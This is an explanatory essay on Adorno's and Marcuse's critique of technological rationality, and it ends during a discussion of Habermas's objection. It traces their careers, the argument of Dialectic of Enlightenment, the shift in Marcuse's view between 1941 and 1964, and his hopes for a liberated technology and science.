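# Adorno and Marcuse on technological rationality, liberated technology and political action

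## Who were Adorno and Marcuse, and what critique of reason did they share?

Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) and Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) were German philosophers and social critics who worked for the Institute for Social Research, a research centre founded in Frankfurt in 1923. Historians of philosophy group its members as the Frankfurt School and call their work critical theory, meaning a study of society that compares what exists with what could exist. Both men left Germany after the Nazis took power and spent the war in the United States, where they came to a similar diagnosis of modern societies. They thought these societies had become very good at finding efficient means but had almost stopped asking what the means were for. This narrowed form of reason is usually called instrumental reason. Adorno and Marcuse agreed less about what could follow from the diagnosis, and in 1969 they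 quarrelled by letter over the student movement.

### The Institute and the two careers

Felix Weil funded the Institute for Social Research. According to the Institute's *The History of the IfS*, its first director, Carl Grünberg, devoted it to the history of Marxism and the labour movement. Max Horkheimer, the philosopher who took over around 1930, moved it away from orthodox Marxism towards a social criticism that drew on several disciplines. The Gestapo shut the Frankfurt institute in July 1933 for "subversive activities", but by then Horkheimer had moved its work to Geneva. In 1934 it settled at Columbia University in New York.

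Marcuse moved to Freiburg in 1928 to study with Martin Heidegger. For about four years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, he tried to combine Heidegger's philosophy of existence with Marx's critique of capitalism. They parted in 1932 as Heidegger moved towards National Socialism. Marcuse officially joined the Institute on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler took power. Jansen (2009), in *Etablierung im Exil*, quotes a letter to Horkheimer in which Adorno complained that Horkheimer was now doing philosophy with a man whose Jewishness alone had kept him from being a fascist, and who by his own account owed everything to Heidegger. Adorno also pointed out that Horkheimer could have given him the Geneva post.

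The charge was unfair, and it did not keep Marcuse out of the inner circle. But Adorno was right to notice Heidegger's influence on Marcuse. Douglas Kellner, a philosopher who wrote the 1991 introduction to Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), finds that the book's picture of a technological world resembles Heidegger's. Adorno did not draw on Heidegger in this way. He attacked Heidegger's philosophy in his inaugural lecture at Frankfurt in 1931 and kept attacking it into the 1960s.

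Adorno trained as a composer as well as a philosopher, studying with Alban Berg in Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, he had taught at university for only two years when the Nazis expelled him. He went to Oxford, then New York, then southern California, where Horkheimer had also gone. Marcuse followed them west in May 1941, hoping to work closely with Horkheimer again. But the Institute was short of money and there were no jobs in Los Angeles, so in 1942 he went to Washington. He worked first at the Office of War Information and then at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, where he analysed Nazi Germany. Jansen adds that he also wanted to join the fight against Hitler.

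After the war Adorno's and Marcuse's careers diverged. Adorno returned to Frankfurt in 1949, helped Horkheimer rebuild the Institute, and became its director in 1958. He and Horkheimer later explained that they had expected to achieve more in Germany than anywhere else, in both theory and practice. Marcuse wavered for years. In 1946 he urged Horkheimer to revive the Institute's journal, then drafted 33 theses for it that called for an uncompromising Marxist stand against both the neo-fascist and Soviet systems. Jansen suspects that the theses alarmed Horkheimer and Adorno, who had a fresh start in Frankfurt to protect. In 1950 Horkheimer told Marcuse that he was pressing the university to offer him a vacant chair in philosophy. Two months later Horkheimer wrote that he had got Adorno onto the list.

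Marcuse took a professorship at Brandeis University in Massachusetts in 1954, aged 55, and moved to the University of California, San Diego, in 1965. When a German television interviewer asked why he had never gone back, he said he could no longer imagine a life in Germany. Jansen doubts that he ever seriously meant to return. Adorno was responsible for an institute from the 1950s, a duty Marcuse did not share.

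### What they inherited

Adorno and Marcuse drew on three older ideas throughout their writing on technology. The first is rationalisation, Max Weber's term for the long process in which calculation and fixed rules replace custom and personal judgement. A village banker, for example, might once have lent to a farmer because he knew the family. A modern bank adds up income, debts and past payments, and any clerk who follows the table gets the same answer. The new method is quicker and often fairer, but nobody using it has to ask whether the loan will do the farmer any good. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941), Marcuse quotes Weber on bureaucracy as the companion of mass democracy.

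Marx supplied the distinction between forces and relations of production. Suppose a shoe factory has the machines and skilled workers to supply a whole town cheaply, but its owner runs it at half capacity because full production would lower the price. The capacity of the machines and workers belongs to the forces of production, while the ownership that lets one man hold back production belongs to the relations. This distinction lets a critic condemn how a society uses its machines without condemning the machines. Marcuse saw the same conflict when firms shelve inventions because using them would interfere with profitable sales.

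Reification means that relations between people come to look like things with a force of their own. When a landlord tells a tenant to leave because "rents have gone up", the rise sounds like a natural event, although owners decided to ask for more and the law allowed them to. Marx had described this effect in his analysis of commodities. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács combined Marx's analysis with Weber's idea of rationalisation, and argued that offices, timetables and calculations could hide social relations just as prices do.

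Delanty and Harris (2021) argue in *Critical theory and the question of technology* that this combination made the Frankfurt account of technology possible. Marx had mostly treated technology as machinery that supplements labour, but Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse could also treat it as a form of reason, tied to capitalism but with a dynamic of its own. Delanty and Harris also find no nostalgia in their writings for an age before machines, which separates the three thinkers from conservative critics of the time such as Oswald Spengler. In 1941 Marcuse added that private power can pass for reason itself, so that someone who obeys a large, efficient firm seems only to be obeying logic.

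### The argument of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*

Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) gave the shared critique its fullest statement in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, where they set out to explain why humanity was sinking into barbarism when it had the means for a truly human life. They began the book in 1942, circulated a duplicated version in 1944 under the title *Philosophical Fragments*, and published it in Amsterdam in 1947 with some of the Marxist economic vocabulary toned down. They use "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought, of which the eighteenth-century movement is only one part. They openly assume that a free society is impossible without enlightenment, so they criticise it in order to defend it. They summarise the critical part of their argument in two theses: "Myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology."

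The opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, starts from people's fear of a nature they cannot predict. They believe they will be free of fear once nothing is unknown. Myth is already enlightenment in the sense that it is an early attempt to explain nature and act on it. A story that traces a storm to an angry god gives the storm a cause, and a sacrifice gives people something to do about it.

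Science masters nature far more effectively than magic did, by ignoring whatever makes a thing particular. Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate the change with two animals. When a priest sacrifices a hind in place of a daughter, one creature already stands for another, which is a step towards abstract thought. But the occasion makes that hind holy, and no other animal can replace it. A laboratory rabbit is only a specimen, and any other rabbit would serve. In this way of thinking, people come to distrust anything they cannot calculate or use.

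Francis Bacon, the English philosopher whom they treat as the herald of modern science, had promised that knowledge would make human beings masters of nature. "Technology is the essence of this knowledge," they write. The German word *Technik* covers techniques and procedures as well as machines, and their explanation fits this wider sense. The purpose of such knowledge is method, the exploitation of other people's labour and capital, rather than the joy of understanding. Anyone with the means can use it, merchants as much as kings, and it works as well on the battlefield as in the factory. They mention actual machines only in passing, describing the radio as a refined printing press and the dive bomber as better artillery.

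Horkheimer and Adorno retell an episode from the *Odyssey* to show that mastering nature also harms the master. Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax, orders them to row as hard as they can, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen without being able to act. To survive he must suppress his own desire, and the more the song attracts him, the tighter he has the ropes drawn. They take this as a picture of how the self came about. A person who can stick to a purpose has learned to treat his own impulses as another part of nature to control. Because the song can have no consequences for Odysseus, it is reduced to something like a concert.

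The rowers lose more than Odysseus does, since they never hear the song and cannot speak to one another. Odysseus can listen because he owns land and has others to work for him, and he treats them as he treats the sea and the ship, as means of getting past the Sirens. Horkheimer and Adorno compare the rowers to workers in a modern factory, all made to work at one rhythm. In the modern factory age, the methods that made nature manageable (measuring, standardising, treating each case as a specimen) apply to people too. As they put it, "Animism had endowed things with souls; industrialism makes souls into things." Individuals learn to see themselves as statistics, and as successes or failures according to how well they adapt.

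The sequence from fear to mastery, self-control and command is better read as an order of explanation than as a chronology. According to the chapter, a thinker's detachment from objects rests on the older detachment of a ruler who has servants to handle things for him. Command over people is therefore present from very early on, and doesn't simply begin when people who have conquered nature misapply the same technique to each other.

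The last step in the argument is the return to myth. Reason that only registers and uses facts cannot judge them. Unemployment or the power of a few companies then seems as unalterable as fate did to the heroes of Greek tragedy, though people make these conditions every day. This is reification again, now covering a whole society, and it is what Horkheimer and Adorno mean when they write that enlightenment reverts to mythology.

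The reading of the Sirens is brilliant, but an episode in Homer can only illustrate a claim about the whole of Western reason, not establish it. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in 1966 that they had worked from social phenomena of the 1930s and 1940s in America. In 1969 they wrote that they no longer stood by everything in the book, though they did stand by its warning about an administered world, in which organisation and management reach into all of life.

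The argument also contains a tension. If technology is the essence of a knowledge that aims at domination, changing its owners would hardly fix it. Yet near its end, *The Concept of Enlightenment* denies that technology as such stands in the way of fulfilment, and blames a social context that makes people blind. It even finds some hope in tools, because language and machines may serve the powerful but work only if many people can grasp them, and that general availability is already an implicit criticism of rule by a few. The essay places its hope in thinking that recognises its own part in domination, but it does not explain what such thinking would change in a factory.

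### Who influenced whom

Kellner thinks it is wrong to read *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) as a more readable version of the *Dialectic*, which appeared seventeen years earlier, and the dates support him. In 1941, before Horkheimer and Adorno had begun writing the *Dialectic*, Marcuse published an essay on technology in the Institute's journal, in which he described how industrial efficiency was turning independent judgement into compliance.

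The *Dialectic* grew out of a large treatise on dialectical thinking that the members of the Institute discussed together through the 1930s. Dialectical thinking criticises a state of affairs through its own contradictions and unrealised possibilities. Horkheimer consulted Marcuse, Adorno and others about the treatise, and Kellner reports in his introduction to Marcuse that Marcuse badly wanted to write it with him. Adorno became the co-author after Marcuse had left for Washington. If the Institute had had more money in 1942, Marcuse might have been the co-author instead.

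Kellner concludes that the members of the Institute were converging on the same ideas and shaping one another's work. Adorno certainly influenced Marcuse later. Marcuse cites Adorno's essays in *One-Dimensional Man*, and Kellner reads the book's chapter on culture as updating what Horkheimer and Adorno had written about the entertainment industry. In 1978 Marcuse told Kellner that Adorno's work had become increasingly important to him in the 1960s and 1970s.

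The dates show that Marcuse did not need the *Dialectic* to arrive at his critique of technology, but they don't show that Horkheimer and Adorno took theirs from him. The three had talked for years, so it is probably impossible to say who thought of what first. The most reasonable conclusion is that they influenced each other.

The two accounts also differ in how far back they trace the damage. Marcuse's 1941 account begins with the free individual of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, whose independence large-scale industry later eroded. He therefore treats the damage as fairly recent and attributes it to the way one kind of economy has organised its machines. Horkheimer and Adorno go back to Homer and treat the damage as nearly as old as the self.

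## What did Marcuse mean by technological rationality?

Marcuse used "technological rationality" to mean a way of thinking that treats whatever keeps the apparatus running efficiently as rational. "Apparatus" was his word for industry's devices, institutions and organisations in their existing social setting. A clerk who thinks this way may be clever and conscientious, but he will look for a quicker way to process eviction notices without it occurring to him to ask whether the tenants should have to leave. Marcuse described this attitude in 1941 and returned to it in 1964, by then with a much darker view of machines and the science behind them.

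### How competition produced compliance

In his 1941 essay, Marcuse distinguishes technics from technology. Technics means the machines and technical processes of industry, transport and communication. Technology means the whole social process that includes technics, the people who invent and tend the machines, and the groups who direct their use. In a railway, the engines and signals are technics, while technology also includes the owners, the drivers and the commuters who live by the timetable. Marcuse therefore says that technics by itself can promote "authoritarianism as well as liberty", while technology, which already contains relations of power, serves as an instrument of control.

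Marcuse's history begins with a free individual who had to work out his rational interest by thinking for himself, which set him against his society. He could not just pursue what he wanted, since his wants might come from the authorities he ought to question. He also needed an economy in which his living depended largely on his own work, so that he could see his achievements as his own.

Free competition created that economy and then destroyed it. The firm with the best machinery produced most cheaply, so it drove weaker competitors out of business or made them dependent. As it grew, it could afford still better machinery. People who might once have run their own workshops now worked for large enterprises, which judged their performance by standards they had not chosen. An employee's freedom shrank to finding the best means to a goal that someone else had set. Marcuse calls this kind of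 performance "efficiency", which counts only for its value to the apparatus. He contrasts it with individual achievement, which is complete in the work itself, as when a cabinetmaker knows that a table is good before anyone buys it.

Once people measure reason by efficiency, protest begins to look irrational. Marcuse's evidence is scientific management, the American engineer F. W. Taylor's system for organising work by exact measurement. Its advocates promised to replace force and opinion in the workshop with fact and law, so that a code of laws would settle a workman's complaint, whatever he or the manager thought. A worker who objects to the pace then seems to be disputing facts, even though somebody decided to measure his output and not his exhaustion. Marcuse thought the scheme one of the most profitable ways to streamline autocracy.

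His best-known example, a gentler one, is a man who drives to a distant place and chooses his route from highway maps, on which towns, lakes and mountains appear as obstacles to go round. Signs give him instructions and even direct his attention to the beauties of nature. Others have built parking spaces where the view is widest and put up giant advertisements where he should stop for "the pause that refreshes", a Coca-Cola slogan. Marcuse admits that all this is for the driver's benefit, safety and comfort. Others have done his thinking for him, "and perhaps for the better", and if he insisted on his freedom of action he would only look like a crank.

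The example works because the driver isn't obeying a tyrant. Each instruction is sensible, and he gets what he wants. But the road that saves him time also exposes him to advertising, and he can't easily separate what helps him travel from what helps advertisers sell. Marcuse thought this was the general condition of the machine age, in which whatever is technically expedient is also expedient for profit.

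Still, a man who follows a map has not necessarily lost his judgement, since he may be planning a strike as he drives. Marcuse must also claim that people carry habits of compliance from machines into offices, schools, public meetings and entertainment. He takes much of this from Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who argued that machine work trains people to see the world as a set of measurable facts. Neither Veblen's argument nor Marcuse's use of it is evidence that people who work with machines think less critically about other things.

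### Technological and critical truth

Marcuse thought that this change had split the idea of truth in two. Technological truth consists of propositions that hold only for the functioning of the apparatus. "A second shift will lower the cost per unit" is true or false in this sense, and anyone who wants to survive in business must take it seriously. Critical truth consists of judgments about the apparatus itself, and it belongs to what Marcuse called critical rationality. A critic who reasons this way starts from the autonomy that individualistic society promised everyone and asks whether that society has kept its promise. He can therefore accuse the society of injustice by its own ideals.

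Marcuse does not think the two sets of truths wholly contradict each other, because critical rationality preserves or transforms many technological truths. A free society would still have to know how to run a power station. A critical truth can also become a technological one. Marcuse's example is the idea that every individual has inalienable rights, which began as a criticism of power but which people have often interpreted in favour of efficiency and concentrated power. For instance, a right to property that once protected a farmer from a king may later protect a corporation from its workers.

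The second qualification explains how opposition could disappear while people kept using its vocabulary. The fascists borrowed the labour movement's criticism of capitalism and aimed it at "Jewish capitalism" and "Western plutocracy". Elsewhere, rival business groups used the same criticism against one another, and newspaper columnists made it familiar. Marcuse thought this familiarity weakened the criticism, because critical ideas stay true only while they direct people towards possibilities their society has not realised.

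Marcuse found the same process in labour organisations. To face giant firms, workers needed mass parties and unions with officials and discipline, and these came to resemble what they opposed. Organisational success then mattered more than aims that went beyond the existing order. Marcuse quotes Veblen, who wrote shortly after the First World War that the American Federation of Labor had become another vested interest, defending its own margin of privilege and profit. Marcuse says the same was true of the labour bureaucracies in leading European countries.

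If, as Marcuse argues, critical rationality can fully develop only in groups that do not copy the apparatus, then the groups best able to criticise society may be the least able to change it. But he gives very little evidence that organisation must weaken a group's critical rationality, and he passes over what unions won. A union that bargains for a shorter working day has in one sense become part of the system, but it has also given its members time that their employer would have taken.

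### Efficiency in the service of terror

Nazi Germany was Marcuse's main example of how efficient technics could serve oppression. He called the Third Reich a form of "technocracy" because the needs of imperial expansion, worked out with technical precision, overrode both ordinary profitability and the general welfare. Besides using brute force, which he wrote was foreign to technology, the regime intensified labour, trained the young, spread propaganda and organised its government, industrial and party offices as efficiently as possible. It also kept its people in scarcity despite a highly mechanised economy. Marcuse expected fascism to fail eventually by its own standard, because it had to hold back the productive forces and would fall to a more efficient power.

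Abromeit, in *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism?*, traces this analysis into Marcuse's wartime reports for the American government, where Marcuse argued that most Germans complied out of cold self-preservation rather than deep faith in Nazi ideas. Abromeit objects that these reports, written before anyone knew the full extent of the murder of the Jews, did not deal adequately with antisemitism. The objection exposes a limit of technological rationality as a concept, which can help explain why an official carried out an order without asking what it was for, but not why the regime wanted to kill an entire people.

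In 1941 Marcuse blamed power for such uses, and he applied the same reasoning to ordinary firms. Standardised methods were making jobs more alike, so training could prepare most people for work that had once seemed to require special talent. Increasingly, "the division of power" rather than the division of work separated engineers and managers from everyone else. He also rejected the theory that managers were becoming a new ruling class, on the grounds that their authority came from their social position rather than their technical performance.

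### Science and the control of nature

By 1964 Marcuse was writing about prosperous societies without terror. *One-Dimensional Man* begins its first chapter with the "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" of advanced industrial civilisation. Marcuse calls such societies totalitarian, meaning that vested interests coordinate people's lives by shaping their needs. The word is badly chosen because it likens advertising to secret policing. But the shift to prosperous societies matters, because their critics cannot simply blame a dictator for misusing the machines.

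In chapter 6 of the book, Marcuse argues that the general direction in which science was used was "inherent in pure science", even where scientists had no practical purpose in mind, and did not arise merely because science fell into the wrong hands. His argument starts from the idea that modern science no longer sees purposes in nature. Lotz (2026), in *The origin of one-dimensionality*, illustrates this with a tree. Medieval thinkers believed a tree had an essence and a place in an ordered cosmos, while a modern scientist asks how it functions and describes it through quantities and laws.

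Once nature has no ends of its own, knowing what is true about it no longer settles what is good. A biologist can establish how fast a forest grows, but can't use biology alone to decide whether it should be left standing. Peace and justice likewise become matters of preference. People may sincerely honour these ideals, but the ideals have little influence compared with the daily necessities of business and politics, which look like hard facts.

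The scientist's idea of matter also changes. Marcuse quotes the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker, who wrote that physics defines matter "as a possible object of man's manipulation". A science of this kind favours no particular purpose. Marcuse argues that science suits domination because of this neutrality, which most people would take as a reason to trust it. If things have no purposes that deserve respect, the only limit on what people may do to them is the resistance of matter. Somebody still has to supply the purposes, and in practice the people who control the apparatus do so.

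Marcuse sees a similar change in society. Modern society freed people from personal dependence on masters and lords, then related them to one another as quantities of labour, measured in hours. Where his argument moves from science to the workplace, he connects the two changes by quoting Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that the rationalisation of work carries "the elimination of qualities" from science into daily experience. The translation is Marcuse's own, and the chapter's note 19 gives the source as page 50 of *Dialektik der Aufklärung*, the German original of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

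### The technological a priori

Marcuse calls the outlook behind technological rationality the technological a priori. Philosophers call something a priori if it is in place before any particular experience and shapes what people can find in that experience. Marcuse argues that modern science approaches nature as "stuff of control and organization" before anyone builds a particular machine, much as a person can see a forest only as timber before picking up a saw.

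In a note, Marcuse denies that physicists design their concepts as tools, and suggests that "instrumentalist horizon" might be a clearer phrase. He thinks this horizon changes with society and is not a permanent feature of the human mind. Galileo observed the same stars as the ancients, but he lived in a different society, which opened new ways of ordering what he saw. Marcuse therefore resists the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that scientific concepts can be traced back to inherited biological structures of action.

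Marcuse writes that one may still insist that an electronic computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, and that a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, can be as useful to a war party as to a peace party. He does not deny that this is true of individual machines, and he repeats the Marxist view that the social mode of production, not technics, is the basic historical factor. But he argues that when technics becomes the universal form of production, it shapes a whole culture. For example, if both administrations use their computers to turn citizens into files and sort them by productivity, they come to treat people in much the same way, even though the computer could serve either system equally well.

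Marcuse drew on Edmund Husserl for the historical side of his argument. Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. In his late work on the crisis of the European sciences, he argued that science grows out of the life-world, the everyday world in which people act before they theorise. In his account, geometry began as the practice of measuring land. Mathematicians then replaced uneven fields with perfect shapes. This made their results exact, and their formulas let people predict what would happen in practice. Later scientists forgot where the method came from and mistook its ideal shapes for reality.

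Marcuse adds a social conclusion, which he admits may be an overinterpretation. If science is a technique of one particular life-world, it can extend that world enormously while leaving that world's aims unexamined. Scientific theories may change repeatedly while people relate to nature and to one another as before. Husserl hoped to correct the error through philosophical reflection. As Lotz points out, Husserl did not consider politics and social institutions, which is where Marcuse thought the problem lay.

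Marcuse cites his former teacher Heidegger much more briefly, but at an important point. He quotes Heidegger's claims that modern man treats the whole of Being as raw material for production, and that machines only carry out a relation to the world that came before them. These claims are very nearly the technological a priori. Lotz reads the chapter as almost a direct comment on Heidegger, whereas Abromeit thinks Marcuse owed more to Husserl and much more to Marx. Abromeit is right about the framework, since Marcuse ties the a priori to a specific society and Heidegger never developed an adequate account of modern society. But Marcuse quotes Heidegger for the idea that an attitude to nature comes before the machinery, and without that idea the chapter would be a fairly ordinary Marxist argument about who controls technics.

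### What changed between 1941 and 1964

In 1941 Marcuse held that technics could serve liberty or oppression, depending on the social apparatus around it. In 1964 he rejected the neutrality of technology and wrote that domination operates "already in the concept and construction of techniques". On the earlier view, for example, whether an assembly line oppresses workers would depend on who owns it and who decides how fast it runs. On the later view, it would also matter that engineers designed the line so that workers could not set their own pace, because that design would remain under new owners.

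Part of the contrast comes from a change in vocabulary. In 1941 Marcuse had defined technology as a social process that included power, so even then he considered only technics neutral. By 1964 he distinguished the two words less carefully. Abromeit argues that the theory stayed essentially the same from about 1940 until the late 1960s, and that phenomenology only clarified and deepened it. That is true of technological rationality and of Marcuse's belief that technology could also help to free people. The argument is less convincing about technics, because a machine that any group could use for its own ends is different from one whose design already favours control.

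Marcuse's later position combines claims of very different strength. In his *Book Review* of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's *The Ruthless Critique of Everything Existing* (2023), Ian Angus separates three of them: that technology and science now form a total system that shuts out opposition, as ideology once did; that machines designed under capitalism have hierarchical control built into them; and that the concepts of modern science orient it towards social domination in advance. The claim about machines is the easiest to defend, because a critic can examine a particular machine and compare it with alternatives. The claim about science is much harder to defend. According to Angus, Feenberg thinks Marcuse confused nature as science describes it with nature as people live in it. A doctor can test a patient's blood without coming to see the patient as a chemical process, so people can use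 a science that leaves out purposes without ignoring purposes elsewhere.

### Capitalism or technical reason?

Marcuse's critics have long complained that he never settled whether he blamed capitalism or technical reason itself for domination. If capitalism is the cause, a different society could put existing science and technics to better use, but if technical reason is the cause, a change of ownership would not remove it. Feenberg's *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology* collects statements by Marcuse that support both readings. Marcuse writes that socialism could use technological rationality once it was free of its exploitative features, but also that nobody can isolate technology from its use. He calls technology the great vehicle of reification, and elsewhere calls science and technology the great vehicles of liberation.

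Feenberg traces the difficulty in Marcuse's account to its reliance on two arguments. The first, taken from Marx, is that capitalism adapts science and technology to its own needs and so withholds their benefits. The second, which Feenberg calls "ontological", is closer to Heidegger and holds that technical reason is suited to domination by its very nature. Feenberg thinks Marcuse wanted the force of the second argument without having to reject modern technology altogether, but is not convinced that Marcuse ever reconciled the two.

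Another critic, Joachim Bergmann, attacked the idea of a repressed potential. Marcuse often condemned society for wasting capacities that could end poverty and toil. Bergmann argued that to know how much a society is wasting, a critic must measure its technical powers apart from the biased machines in which they now exist. That would seem to bring back the neutral technics that Marcuse had given up. A partial answer is that a critic can compare one design with another without imagining a technics that serves no purpose. This would justify the claim that better machines are possible, but would hardly support a confident estimate of how much freedom they would bring.

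The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry, but its example does not settle whether the problem lies in capitalism or in technical reason itself. In *Soviet Marxism* (1958), as Abromeit reports, Marcuse found technological rationality at work there too, in a system that treated dissent as both a crime and "a technical stupidity". This seems to count against technical reason itself, but Marcuse also blamed the Soviet drive to catch up with the West, and thought that technological rationality might become "a powerful vehicle of liberation" if it were free of that politics.

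Lotz, drawing on Feenberg, answers that Marcuse's later philosophy makes clear that he grounded modern domination in its capitalist form. The later writings do support this. In the remark about vehicles of liberation, written after *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse goes on to say that "only their use and restriction in the repressive society" turns science and technology into vehicles of domination. This is close to his position of 1941. It answers the charge that he condemned technical reason as such, but it does so by weakening what was new in 1964.

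The best reading of chapter 6 itself is that Marcuse blamed a historical project in which the control of nature and the control of people developed together. This would explain why he could attack the form of modern science without treating it as humanity's fate. To establish that such a project existed, he would have had to show how early modern science and early capitalism shaped each other, but he expressly says that this relation is not his concern there. He therefore left out the history that might have resolved the ambiguity, which makes it more than careless wording.

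In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse warns that he will "vacillate throughout between two contradictory hypotheses". The first is that advanced industrial society can contain qualitative change for the foreseeable future. The second is that forces and tendencies exist which may break this containment and explode the society. By qualitative change he means different institutions and a different direction for production, not a larger share of the present goods. He thinks that both tendencies are real but that the first is dominant, partly because the system uses whatever might help overthrow it to prevent that overthrow. An accident might alter the situation, but he argues that even a catastrophe would not bring the change unless people understood their condition and began to think and act differently.

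## Did either of them think technology could be freed from domination?

Both thought technology could be freed from domination, although Marcuse wrote far more about it. In 1941 Marcuse expected people to free themselves largely with the machines they already had, but by 1964 he thought they would have to rebuild the machines. Adorno never described a liberated technology in this way, but in 1968 he denied that machines were the source of the trouble and said that society had neglected the less violent ones. Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who had been Adorno's assistant, thought a fundamentally different technology was impossible.

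### Using the machines that exist

In his 1941 essay, Marcuse argued that once machines no longer served an apparatus that perpetuates scarcity, they could shorten the time people spend producing necessities. People could also share the work that experts kept to themselves, since standardised methods had already made jobs more alike. The obstacle was specialisation, which trains each person for one job and leaves a separate staff to coordinate everybody. A clerk who has worked at every desk, for example, can help run the office instead of relying on a manager to tell her where each form goes next. Marcuse hoped that public administration would open up if citizens controlled it, until society reached "technical self-administration".

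Marcuse even saw a benefit in standardisation. If people no longer had to assert their individuality at work, they could develop it in their own passions, thoughts and ways of speaking. He thought they still wouldn't always be happy, because they would feel the loss of other people more sharply once fear of poverty no longer mingled with their concern for one another.

These hopes explain why Marcuse attacked movements against technology. He argued that those who praised the simple life and condemned big cities taught people to distrust the instruments that could liberate them. "The enemies of technics readily join forces with a terroristic technocracy," he wrote. This was a fair description of Nazi Germany, where propagandists celebrated the peasant while the regime built tanks. But it is too sweeping as a judgment on everyone who has resisted machines, since a weaver who breaks a loom because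 it will halve his wages has not joined forces with a technocracy.

### Building human ends into the machinery

In chapter 9 of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse wants to keep the technical base, which he calls "the very base of all forms of human freedom", but people would have to reconstruct it for different ends. The chapter is titled "The Catastrophe of Liberation", where "catastrophe" means a break in the direction of technical progress, not a collapse of industry. If existing societies kept mechanising, they would reach a limit when machines did all the necessary work that stunts the people who do it. Progress beyond that limit would have to mean a life in free time, with everyone's vital needs met.

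Marcuse writes that the new ends would operate "in the construction of the machinery, and not only in its utilization". For example, engineers who plan a mine only for a low cost per tonne will leave the miners to put up with the dust, but if the miners' health is also an aim from the start, they will lay out the tunnels around the ventilation. Marcuse calls this the translation of values into technical tasks. In support, he quotes Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, who thought that people wrongly treated questions about purposes as ethical or even religious rather than technical.

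Marcuse's main example is a calculation of the least labour that would meet everyone's vital needs. A town of 10,000 people might need two million hours of work a year to feed, house and care for everybody and to replace worn-out equipment. If 5,000 of them can work, each would work 400 hours a year, or eight hours a week for fifty weeks. Any further hours would serve some other purpose, and the townspeople could ask whose purpose it was. Marcuse's calculation assumes that a society uses its resources to meet these needs, that no other interests restrict that use, and that the society can still accumulate the capital it needs to develop. He says that freedom from want can be quantified in this sense, and so can the reduction in fear that better care for the sick and old would bring.

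The calculation would be useful, but it depends on a decision about what people need, which no calculation can make. Marcuse himself insists that needs are historical and that people in a free society would have different ones. He partly answers this problem by arguing that technology freed from exploitation would depend more on political direction, because free individuals would have to set its goals. He also warns that handing all technical power to a new state and a central plan would only move the old mystification elsewhere. But he says very little about how free individuals would agree on their goals.

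### Nature, art and work

Marcuse thought that the pacification of existence, his term for a reduction of toil, want, fear and violence, would still require mastery of nature. He distinguished repressive mastery from liberating mastery, which reduces misery and cruelty. Farmers can cultivate soil without destroying it, and people can clear part of a forest without stripping a whole region. He didn't think nature was kind if left alone. Disease is natural, and so is big fish eating little fish, "though it may not seem natural to the little fish". He suspected that people who glorify the natural are often protecting an unjust society. Yet he also counted the ill-treatment of animals as part of the hell that human beings have made on earth. His distinction between the two kinds of mastery is clear enough for soil and forests, but he gave no rule for harder cases, such as a dam that prevents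 floods but submerges a valley.

Marcuse looked to art for a model of liberating mastery. He recalls the Greek view that artists and engineers both work from an idea of what they are making. An architect starts from the idea of a dwelling, and the builder of a nuclear weapon from the idea of an explosion. He takes from Hegel the view that art "reduces" its object by removing the external circumstances that keep it from appearing free. An engineer who worked in this spirit would remove whatever serves only profit or show. That would include most of the new car Marcuse describes at the start of the chapter, since he finds its power unnecessary, its size idiotic and its surface cheap.

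So far art has only been able to show a life without fear as an illusion, but Marcuse hoped that art would become "a technique for destroying this business and this misery". Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, traces the idea to the early twentieth-century avant-garde, especially the surrealists, who wanted to end the separation of art from daily life. Feenberg admits that the idea sounds wildly implausible but thinks it makes intuitive sense if we compare the buildings of Ludwig Mies van der Rohe and Frank Lloyd Wright. Mies's suggest a technology that displays its power, while Wright's suggest one that fits people into their surroundings.

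Marcuse did not expect work to turn into art. He quotes Marx's statement that "labor cannot become play", which he says rules out every romantic idea of abolishing labour. People would still have to produce what they need, but they would do less of it and do it differently. Marx also wrote that free time turns a person into a different subject, who then changes the process of production. A nurse who worked twenty hours a week would still have to change dressings, but she would arrive rested and would have had time to think about how the ward should run. Marcuse thought the richest countries would have to give up much of their present consumption. He denied that this meant a return to "healthy and robust poverty", because a society that stopped producing waste and weapons would have more to distribute.

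### A different science

Marcuse makes his boldest claim at the end of chapter 6, after arguing that modern science has tied the control of nature to the control of people. If a free society broke this link, he writes, scientists would develop their hypotheses in a different experimental context, that of a pacified world. They would arrive at different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts".

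On a modest reading, Marcuse means that scientists with different aims would establish facts that nobody had looked for. Agronomists who wanted a field to stay fertile for centuries, for example, would study fungi and erosion that a company interested only in the next harvest might ignore. This is plausible, but it hardly requires a new science. On a stronger reading, scientists in a free society could repeat an old experiment and get a different result, and Marcuse gives no reason to believe that.

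Marcuse probably wanted something in between, but he never says exactly what. He grants that contemporary science is far more objectively valid than earlier science. He also expects readers to suspect him of wanting a "qualitative physics" that would put purposes back into nature. He admits the suspicion is justified and says he can only assert that he intends nothing so obscurantist. Chapter 9 offers a better answer, because there the purposes return as technical aims that people set for themselves and don't have to find in nature.

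### Habermas's objection

Habermas (1968), in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?*, considered the strongest form of the idea of a new science. If class interests had shaped the form of modern science and technology, he reasoned, emancipation was inconceivable without a revolution in both. He thought Marcuse was tempted by the promise, familiar from Jewish and Protestant mysticism, that fallen nature would rise again. But he argued that modern science could be one historical project among others only if at least one alternative was conceivable, and that a new science would have to come with a new technology.

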